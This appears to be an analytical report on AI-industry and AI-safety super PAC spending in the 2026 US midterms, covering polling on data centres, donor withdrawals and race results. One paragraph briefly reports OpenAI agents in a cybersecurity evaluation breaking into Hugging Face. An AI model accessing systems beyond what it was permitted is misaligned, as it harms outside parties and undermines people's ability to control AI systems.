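The public learned about the committee's largest known effort from the press. Tony's Kansas City's *Data Center PAC Spends EPIC Cash In Kansas Elections* (2026) quotes an NBC News report that the committee was spending more than $1.5 million to support Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor of Kansas. NBC News attributed the figure to a person familiar with the spending and described the committee as an offshoot of Leading the Future. Voters who saw that report could guess where the money came from, but they couldn't look up who had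 funded this spending.

Building the Future was a new tactic, and its timing fits Sledge's account better than that of the Delaware companies, but it was hardly a retreat from public view. Its name and purpose tied it to data centres, the part of the AI industry that was drawing the most anger, and they were a central issue in the race it entered. Masterson's Democratic opponent, Cindy Holscher, had promised to pause new data centres and beat him by fewer than 8,000 votes (Gibbs, 2026, *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*). Because this was a race for governor, The Intercept's count of congressional spending excludes the $1.5 million, which was about half of what both networks together had spent on contested congressional races in the general election by late October.

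## What voters thought of AI and of its money

In 2026 polls, most Republicans and most Democrats opposed data centres near their homes and wanted government safeguards on AI, but very few named AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Sledge's headline, which said the AI lobby had learned that "Everyone Hates AI", overstates these results.

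A voter could dislike data centres, support AI rules or distrust the industry's political money without holding the other two views, and each would have affected the super PACs differently. News reports often treated the three as a single attitude.

### Data centres near home

The best-known figure comes from the polling firm Gallup, which asked Americans on March 2–18 whether they would favour or oppose a data centre in their area to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that about seven in ten were opposed (48% strongly), while only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

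Gallup had never asked this question before, so its survey can't show a change in opinion, although The Intercept's podcast page linked to it to support Sledge's remark about the public's "transformation" on AI over the past year. Other pollsters asked more than once and found that opposition had risen. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a 12-point rise in four months, based on its latest survey of 1,320 adult citizens. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports a larger rise over nine months in polling by the London firm PF Global. Rasmussen Reports found a smaller increase between July, when Rasley gave its figures in *Data Centers*, and late November, when it published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

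| When (2026) | Pollster | Where the data centre would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| March | Gallup | In the respondent's area | 71% |
| March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In the respondent's area | 49% |
| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In the respondent's area | 61% |
| July | Rasley, on Rasmussen's poll | In the respondent's community | 52% |
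| October | Politico | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| November | Rasmussen Reports | Locally | 57% |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results from the same month differed by 22 points, as much as the rise Politico measured between January and October. Differences in wording and answer choices can evidently affect results as much as nine months of news, so only repeated polls by the same pollster are a good measure of change. All three pollsters with repeated polls found that opposition had grown.

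Opposition to local data centres may have grown less than Politico's numbers suggest. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research surveyed 4,655 people online for Climate Power (2026), a climate campaign group, and a majority already opposed data centres near their homes. Politico found only 28% opposed a few weeks later. In the December survey, 52% had heard little or nothing about new data centres being built in the US, and only 11% had heard a lot. People who have barely thought about a subject may pick a side if pressed, and stay neutral otherwise. Some of the later rise was probably those people making up their minds. In June, few people yet claimed to know a lot about the subject, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

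The opposition was bipartisan, though Democrats felt it more strongly. Annenberg found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed. In Gallup's survey, majorities in every party group opposed a local data centre, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. KSL's *New polling reveals Utahn's opinions on data centers in their neighborhoods* found more hostility in heavily Republican Utah than in the country as a whole. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reported that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between the parties in the places that voted to restrict data centres in November.

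Most opponents, however, objected to the effects of data centres rather than to AI itself, and many of their complaints could also apply to a large factory. In April, Gallup asked opponents on a web panel for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources a data centre uses, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI came mostly from the rest.

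Many Americans opposed new data centres even outside their own communities. In the ABC News poll, about two-thirds opposed building them anywhere in the country, and opposition to building them in respondents' own communities was only somewhat higher.

### Rules for AI

More people supported AI regulation than opposed data centres in most polls, and the parties were closer together on regulation. In July, the Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked whether new AI programs that make important decisions, such as on loans or hiring, should first have to pass a government-designed test. Nationally, 78% were in favour, including 82% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans and 67% of independents. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported similar agreement on creating a federal AI agency.

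The test question described the aim as protecting people's data and preventing unintended biases, and it mentioned no drawbacks. Few people would oppose that. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16 whose published results name no sponsor, also attached no drawback to choosing safety. It asked people what they prioritised most in AI, and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. Safety was the choice of 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans.

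Republicans were less united when a question included a trade-off. In May, *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reported a Politico poll that asked people to choose between keeping AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement, 54% chose safety, while MAGA Trump voters split 42% to 42%. This is some evidence that the warnings about China that Leading the Future had made since its launch could persuade some Republican voters.

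*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported just before the election that voters in the two states preferred safety measures to winning the AI race. The article also quotes Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, as saying that "data centers will be built". A voter who agreed with her could want strict rules for AI companies and still welcome the jobs building data centers.

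Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in July that most voters did not want a data centre near them but did not want Congress to get involved either. The two super PAC networks were fighting over federal law, while complaints about local building sites are mostly a matter for county boards. The poll questions about testing also don't show which network's position on preemption voters preferred. Someone who wants AI companies to pass a government test might want a single federal test, or might want states to be free to demand more.

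### Candidates with AI money behind them

On October 8, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) publicised a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three states with close Senate races. The poll seemed to show that the industry's support would badly hurt candidates. About three-quarters of respondents said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew had AI super PAC support. Landymore's *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (2026) reported that a quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centre construction.

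The poll came from Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that is part of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns for stronger AI rules. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), published the day before Common Dreams reported the results, said the super PAC would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. Guardrails Action therefore had an interest in politicians believing that AI money hurt the candidates it supported. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a question of this kind would exaggerate the effect on real votes no matter who asked it.

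The question gives voters a fact that most of them would never otherwise learn. The networks' ads rarely mentioned AI, and their committees had generic names. In a Politico poll, 46% of Americans said they didn't know where their own House candidate stood even on data centres, a much more visible subject. The question also isolates that fact from everything else on the ballot. A Republican in Ohio may dislike AI money and still prefer a Republican backed by it to any Democrat. "Less likely" covers voters who would switch, voters who would disapprove but vote as usual, and committed opponents who were never going to support the candidate.

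According to Landymore, respondents reacted to a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. Super PACs can't donate to candidates, but they can buy ads, which a candidate may not have wanted. Voters would probably judge a politician more harshly for accepting a donation than for being supported by these ads.

Even a small part of the stated effect would matter in a close race. Suppose a candidate is tied at 50%, and three-quarters of their supporters say AI money makes them less likely to vote for the candidate. If only one in ten of those people switched to the opponent, the candidate would lose by 7.5 points. The true figure might be as low as one in a thousand, but few AI-backed candidates would want to take the risk.

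Charles Blaettler, political director of Guardrails Alliance, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". If the poll asked about each group in the same way, the exaggeration should affect all of them about equally, so the ranking is more believable than the three-quarters figure. But the question as reported doesn't separate super PACs that want light regulation from those that want more, so it can't show whether Public First's money would have put voters off as much as Leading the Future's. The public hostility theory can explain why both networks pulled back only if it would have.

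Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, also found distrust of the industry. He told a Newsweek webinar that when voters were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills reports that Persily linked the mood to an older distrust of big technology firms, especially social media companies. AI money may have been unpopular partly because it was corporate money, not just because of anything AI had done.

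### What people said they were voting on

Prices ranked well above AI as an election issue all year. In a survey published on May 1, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Of the staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 6% chose AI and data centres, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Voters' own answers mostly matched these predictions. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates in their district to discuss. The economy came first with 29%, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living. Butler's *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed 3,554 adults on July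 6–12.

The war with Iran also competed for voters' attention. In a spring poll cited by The Daily Signal, 14% named Iran as the most important political issue, 15% named foreign policy and 24% named the economy. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that about two-thirds of adults in a July poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said the war had not been worth fighting.

In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of issues, with 1% saying it had driven their vote. Yet 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters considered data centres a major factor, but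 that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

These results can all be right because the questions were different. Voters who are asked for their single most important issue have to leave out everything else they care about, while those asked whether data centres were a major factor can say yes and then say the same about prices, the war and Trump. Naming a subject in a question also tends to make it seem more important. The 56% is a fair measure of how many voters considered the subject serious, but a poor guide to how many would have voted differently without it.

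Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the low rankings are misleading, because voters who feared that data centres would raise their electricity bills may have answered "cost of living". This is plausible, and the magazine is right that nobody would have named data centres as a top issue in 2024. But the argument treats higher power prices as voters' main objection to data centres, and in Gallup's spring survey, opponents were more likely to mention resources and the environment than costs. Opposition was only slightly higher among people who worried about the price and supply of energy than among those who didn't (73% against 65%), while the gap was much wider for worry about the environment (78% against 52%). Concern about bills may have grown by November, after months of political ads on the subject.

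Party loyalty was stronger than dislike of data centres for most Republicans. CBS's exit polls found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. CBS News (2026) reports that opponents of local data centres in Ohio voted for Sherrod Brown. They may have chosen him for that reason, or Democrats, who were already going to vote for him, may have been more likely to oppose data centres. It is hard to tell which from an exit poll. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The same caution applies to that result, and Climate Power, which released the poll, had been campaigning on the issue.

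Voters had much more settled opinions of Trump than of his AI policy. *Trump and AI* found that 37% of likely voters approved of his job performance and 61% disapproved, which left almost nobody undecided. On his handling of AI, 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were unsure. Among Republicans, 42% were unsure. Many of his supporters had evidently not decided what a loyal Republican should think about AI, which gave Republican candidates some room to criticise data centres without appearing disloyal to the president.

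Voters were also starting to associate data centres with Republicans. In Politico's October poll, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January. 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data centre, while 36% said the same of a Republican. Supporting one was risky for candidates of both parties, since 41% said they would be less likely to back a Republican who did so and 39% said the same of a Democrat.

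### What soured the mood

Power bills gave people a personal reason to care about data centres, even if they lived nowhere near one. Politicians in both parties took the concern seriously. In March, Trump announced voluntary agreements under which technology companies would build or supply their own electricity. Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Brown defeated, backed a bill asking states to consider ways to stop data centres from raising bills. Politico reported that the bill passed the House in September but failed in the Senate.

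Fear of losing work was more widespread. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan worried about spending years and taking on debt to learn a trade that AI might eliminate. He and Persily both thought that AI executives had worsened these fears by publicly predicting job losses. Data centres did little to calm them. In Gallup's survey, more than half of those who favoured a local data centre cited jobs as a reason, but participants in Buchanan's focus groups described the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works".

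In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of AI rules had warned about this kind of failure, but the break-in's effect on opinion is hard to find in the polls. Opposition to data centres was already rising, and Annenberg began its summer interviews in mid-June, so the break-in can't explain much of the increase Annenberg found. It more likely affected people's confidence that companies could control their systems. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but a single poll can't show how many of them the break-in had persuaded.

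The election campaign probably reinforced these views. AdImpact counted 579 ads about data centres in battleground races for Congress and governor, according to Politico. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Axios had observed in June that the industry's super PAC fundraising had itself made AI a more visible issue for voters. The super PAC networks were still spending heavily on primaries in the spring when Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, so public opposition alone had not stopped them.

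## Donors who withdrew and rival groups that grew

At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future's central fund held $31.5 million. Four super PACs that wanted stronger AI rules (three from Public First and the newer Guardrails Alliance) together held about $2.5 million. Axios concluded from the July filings that groups focused on AI safety were far behind the industry in fundraising. In October, Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, and within days its opponents disclosed more than $8 million in new donations, transfers and planned spending.

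Leading the Future's central fund seems to have received little or nothing after March, by which time it had raised $75.1 million. Nearly all of that came from two sources: Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Relying on so few donors left the fund vulnerable if either source reconsidered.

### Brockman's missing $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times to expect the remaining $25 million in the first quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Times and The Wall Street Journal. The money did not come in that quarter or the next. In May, Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In June he wrote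 to OpenAI staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and the Times first reported it on September 30.

The missing gift could account for half of the gap between the $125 million the network announced in February and the $75.1 million its central fund received.

OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. Lovely (2026) reported from internal Slack messages, in Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed employees a draft public statement on June 1. The published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, stated that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and that no outside political group spoke for it. Even if that was true, it could leave employees unsatisfied,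 because the company's president had given $25 million and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped found the network, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". These words support Lovely's view that the staff changed his mind, although the phrase "at this time" left him room to give again. Guardrails Alliance pointed to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Hashim and Irwin mentioned reporting by their own publication, Transformer, as factors in his decision.

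Brockman's gift was overdue by the end of March and he had dropped it by June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the worst of the summer's anger over data centres. This timing counts against the theory that public hostility drove the money away. The people who objected to the gift worked at an AI company, so they probably didn't hate AI, but they disliked their president paying to weaken the rules for it. Yildirim argues that public opinion had made any association with Leading the Future almost poisonous. This may well have made Brockman more determined to stay away by the autumn, but it isn't needed to explain his decision in June.

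By then, Brockman was asking for safeguards himself. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), published by Reuters on October 21, reported that he and five other technology executives had signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Rozen contrasted this with the position of Leading the Future, which opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development and was spending millions to elect members of Congress who agreed.

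Brockman was not strictly contradicting himself, because a person can sign a voluntary agreement and still oppose a law that would make the same promises binding. But declining to give more did not recover his first $25 million, which was a third of everything the central fund had received. Leading the Future declined to comment to the Times on his decision, so most of the public explanation comes from Brockman's messages, his employees and the network's opponents.

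### Conway's regret and Altman's criticism

Politico quoted Jay Carney as saying that Ron Conway regretted ever giving money to Leading the Future, Hashim and Irwin reported in mid-October. Carney is a general partner and head of policy and communications at SV Angel, Conway's investment firm, according to *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026). He was previously Barack Obama's press secretary and then a senior executive at Amazon.

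Legum and Crosby (2026) had reported a month earlier, in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession*, that the AI industry had picked Carney for another job, rebuilding its ties with Democrats. An apology from a Democratic megadonor would help with that, so the remark was partly a message to the party. It is still believable, because Conway had broken with the crypto super PAC Fairshake in 2024 when its Republican spending embarrassed him. This time he had given only to Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, but that evidently did not protect him.

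Democrats had good reason to see the AI industry as siding with Republicans. By mid-September, AI executives and companies had given $42 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to Legum and Crosby. That is more than Leading the Future spent on candidates of both parties in the whole campaign. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers published an open letter urging party leaders to reject the network's money, Yildirim reported. Leaders can't refuse an independent expenditure, but they can make it embarrassing to receive one. The network spends on safe seats mainly to earn goodwill, so it would then get less for its money.

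In an interview with Brendan Bordelon that appeared in Russian as Politico's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry's spending on midterm candidates was clearly not working. He said he understood why people viewed AI so negatively and thought that companies should deal with the problems that worried them. Political spending, he said, would not make anyone like the technology more. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, reports that he had stopped giving to political candidates himself.

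*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reports Altman's comments on whether the spending improved public opinion of AI, though its headline makes them sound like a verdict on the election results. The networks' ads had hardly tried to improve public opinion of AI. A super PAC could fail to do so and still elect most of the candidates it supported, as Leading the Future had done in the primaries.

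In his remarks, Altman distanced himself from the investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future. Politico found that OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in supporting new safety requirements. According to Legum and Crosby, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies" in a September essay that both Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Lehane told reporters the same month that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI companies.

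Altman still wanted lighter rules than Anthropic did. He favoured limits and testing for the most advanced models but opposed licensing for models a generation or two behind them, and he thought society should accept some limited harms in exchange for the technology's benefits. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions had moved close enough to weaken the original reason for the fight between the networks.

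OpenAI also stayed involved in politics, as one of the organisations behind the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that planned to write data centre standards with local politicians and prevent future moratoriums. Yildirim reported that the group was due to start work in 2027 and that its target states included Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Because data centre moratoriums are decided locally, working with local officials may be a better way to prevent them than running ads about a congressman's loyalty to Trump.

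### New money for AI safety

The quarrel at OpenAI led some of its staff to fund opposition to Leading the Future. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with backing from technology workers. The group campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it considers billionaires' efforts to buy elections. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. In July, some OpenAI staff pledged a total of more than $200,000, Stan reported, and in mid-October Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations.

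| Group | Position on AI | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safety rules | $1.65 million in new donations | Hashim and Irwin |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safety rules | $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates | Hashim and Irwin |
| Tomorrow Together | Stronger safety rules | $4 million in announced spending | Hashim and Irwin |
| Public First | Stronger safety rules | $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener | Hashim and Irwin |
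| Alliance for a Better Future | Defended AI and attacked regulation in its Kansas ad | $1.8 million for two Republican Senate candidates | White |

Guardrails Alliance targeted Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to Curi. The two big networks mostly avoided such races. Its $1.2 million covered three candidates, an average of about $400,000 each, while Think Big had given several of its allies packages of around $290,000. If that much help could draw a larger attack on a candidate in a close race, Leading the Future's support was no longer an obvious benefit. Guardrails Alliance was also publicising its own poll on how much voters disliked AI money, which would have given candidates another reason to hesitate to welcome that support.

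Tomorrow Together was newer and openly partisan. It supported AI regulation by attacking Republican senators, including Roger Marshall in Kansas. The two big networks had worked to keep allies in both parties. Tomorrow Together gave up that chance, but it could attack a Republican incumbent without worrying about losing Republican allies.

Public First's $3 million for Wiener was more than twice the $1.3 million that its two party arms held at the end of September, so the money must have come from elsewhere in the network or arrived later. The most likely source is the nonprofit Public First Action, whose donors other than Anthropic are mostly unknown. Hashim and Irwin attributed some of the wider surge in safety money to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought Brockman and Lehane had underestimated how readily these employees would pay to oppose them.

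The conservative Alliance for a Better Future also became more visible in the autumn, but its advertising put it on the industry's side of this argument. In Kansas it defended a senator whom Tomorrow Together attacked, so the most direct general-election clash over AI regulation involved neither of the two big networks.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) took the October surge, a change from July, as a sign of unusual power dynamics in the AI race. But Guardrails Alliance's donations, Tomorrow Together's plans and the Wiener transfer total $8.65 million, less than half of the lowest estimate of what Leading the Future still had. Hashim and Irwin thought the safety groups were willing to outspend Leading the Future, and Hashim bet against any big moves from it before the vote. By Citation Needed's final count, Leading the Future then spent roughly $9 million in the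 last two and a half weeks, about as much as its opponents had just announced.

### Short of donors, with cash in the bank

Hashim and Irwin put the cash held by Leading the Future and its affiliated PACs at over $20 million in mid-October. The Intercept's figure for the network was $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny. The central fund's own accounts explain much of the difference. The fund had received $75.1 million and paid out about $52 million, leaving roughly $23 million. Hashim and Irwin's figure is therefore close to what the central fund alone should have held, even though they describe it as including the affiliates.

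The other $11 million would then have been in the party arms and other committees that The Intercept counted. But the arms had paid $38.7 million of the $40 million they got from the parent fund to their two Delaware companies by October, so those transfers can't account for all of the $11 million. Donors such as Conway and Joe Lonsdale gave to the arms directly, which would account for some of the rest. Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centres, reported no donations through September but spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina soon afterwards, so it must have raised money too. The two counts may also have used different filing dates.

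Either balance was enough for a much bigger autumn campaign. The network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and another $20 million would have nearly quadrupled that. When Brockman's withdrawal became public, Stan also observed that Leading the Future was not short of money.

The fund had reason to spend carefully after losing Brockman, one of its two main donors. Andreessen Horowitz, which had already given $50 million, could have replaced his $25 million without much difficulty, but the filings through September show no sign that it did. The firm may have thought the fund had enough for 2026, or it may have been waiting to see who would control Congress.

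Sledge attributes the pullback to public anger over data centres and AI's threat to jobs. The filings suggest a less direct cause. Employees and Democrats turned against the network, and its donors became uncomfortable. That left the people running it with a reserve they might not be able to replace and fewer candidates who would welcome their spending. Public opinion affected every stage, but the network's troubles with its own side began first.

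Hashim and Irwin found that most of the $4.65 million the network had spent in the previous month went to uncompetitive races, where the money was least likely to change the result. If scarce money had been the main problem, the network should have become choosier about candidates, so the problem looks more like a shortage of good uses for the money.

### Supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act

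The strangest of these expenditures was $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas and co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future reviewed candidates' records before supporting them, and co-sponsorships are public, so the network presumably knew about this one.

The network may have decided not to judge Moran by one bill. Members of Congress co-sponsor many bills that never reach a vote, and Moran could have been close to its position on preemption, which it cared about more. The network had also endorsed Democrats who wanted AI regulation, so it evidently did not require candidates to agree with it on every point. Or it may simply have been paying for access. Hashim and Irwin saw the money as a sign that the network had strayed far from its original mission.

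The network treated Alex Bores very differently from Moran, though Bores's law only required disclosure. Bores was a newcomer in an open primary, where heavy spending might stop him, while Moran was an incumbent who had signed on to someone else's bill. The network seems to have judged candidates partly by how much they threatened its plans and how cheaply it could beat them, and less by how strict their proposals were.

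One payment of $200,000 is under 1% of what the network had spent by then, too little to establish what its leaders wanted. But it did weaken the warning they had spent so much to send in New York. A Republican thinking of co-sponsoring a strict AI bill could now look at Moran's record and conclude that the network would probably respond with supportive ads.

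## The November results and AI as a campaign issue

Leading the Future spent heavily on only one contested general election race in 2026, and its candidate lost. On November 3, South Carolina elected Democrat Annie Andrews to the Senate over Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent, whom the network had supported with about $4.8 million. AI groups also supported many safe candidates who won, but most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Voters in 10 states sided against data centres in almost every local ballot measure about them. Together, these results are not a clear verdict on AI, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in a national swing, and the defeated Republicans included some backed by the industry's allies and some backed by supporters of stricter rules.

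### "Data Center Darline"

Graham had been appointed to her seat. WSOC TV's *Darline Graham campaigns in Lake Wylie, highlighting her conservative record* (2026) reports that she was completing the term of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and wanted a full six-year term. The state held a special primary on August 11, according to Statehouse Report's *SHR 25.32* (2026), and she won the Republican nomination in a runoff. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, was buying ads for her by then. Spending on a Republican primary in a Republican state was typical of the network.

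Reports differ on how much AI groups spent on her. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), a tally for Fortune, lists $4,801,981 from American Mission and Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centres. The morning after the vote, White put the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. Both figures come from White's tracker, so they probably have different cut-off dates, or only one includes the $400,000 that Building the Future had put into the race. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $4.5 million.

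Andrews made this spending part of her campaign. A website called *Data Center Darline* (2026) quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and accused her of backing nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for them. The articles it links to concern the 2025 tax law, which Congress passed while her brother still held the seat, so it is unclear which of her votes the accusation refers to. The site also cited a data centre project of nearly $3 billion in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court, saying they had been denied a meaningful public review.

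Under the heading "Follow the money", the site said a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on Graham and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors. Andrews could name them because Leading the Future disclosed its donors. An opponent of a Public First candidate would have had fewer donors to name.

The site carried the $1.1 million figure in late September, so by Sataua's count, more than three-quarters of the AI money for Graham arrived after Andrews had started attacking Graham over it. Sledge described the industry as pulling back from an angry public, but in this race its largest network was attacked by name and responded by spending more. The network may have thought that Graham needed the help badly enough to justify the bad publicity, or that most voters would never hear about the donors.

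The candidates also disagreed about data centres. A week before the election, Andrews called for a moratorium on them, as ABC Columbia's *U.S. Senate Democratic Nominee Dr. Annie Andrews calls for data center moratorium* (2026) reported. After the election, WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) said the issue had divided the two candidates and that their positions had mattered personally to some voters. Voters had a clearer choice than in Manhattan, where both leading Democrats had supported the same AI law.

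The Associated Press called the race for Andrews on election night (Broderick, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*). She won 51.1% to 46.7%. AI groups were not Graham's biggest outside supporters. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent $13 million trying to defeat Andrews (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*).

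### The other races with AI money

The table lists the main close or unexpectedly lost races in which AI groups spent money. Some of the money went to primaries, and the candidates involved then lost in November.

| Race | AI money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% | Sataua |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% | Sataua |
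| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R). Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% | White and Sataua |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% | Sataua |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost | White |
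| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost | White |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% | White and Sataua |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost | White |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost | White |
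| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost | White |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost | White |

AI groups supported ten Republicans in these races, and nine of them lost. The three Democrats they helped, either directly or by attacking an opponent, all won. Leading the Future supported one of them, Moskowitz. Public First wanted stricter AI rules, and two of the three Republicans it supported lost. In this small group of races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the views of the group paying for the ads.

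In Colorado, Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Evans. You Can Push Back, the super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. White counts this race as a success for AI money, but says the win belonged to the "AI safety" side and the other AI super PACs probably don't see it as shared. North Carolina's 1st District had AI money on both sides. Leading the Future helped Buckhout in her primary, and Guardrails Alliance attacked her in the autumn, when she was running against the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

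On the morning of November 4, White still listed Montana's 1st District and House seats in Michigan, California and Arizona as too close to call. In Montana, Flint conceded to Democrat Sam Forstag before the Associated Press had called the race, Sataua reported. Bill Huizenga, a Republican whom the crypto industry had supported, later lost the Michigan race.

Leading the Future supported Flint in his primary, in a district that Fox News described in April as reliably Republican. Flint won the nomination but lost to a Democrat in November.

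### Separating AI money from crypto money

The most widely repeated figures for the night combine crypto and AI super PACs. White reported that these groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. (The two sums exceed the $92.4 million her tracker counts for all competitive races, so they must include some safer seats.) Most of the losing total was crypto money spent on one race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. That race accounted for more than $64 million, which leaves less than $11 million for all the other losses.

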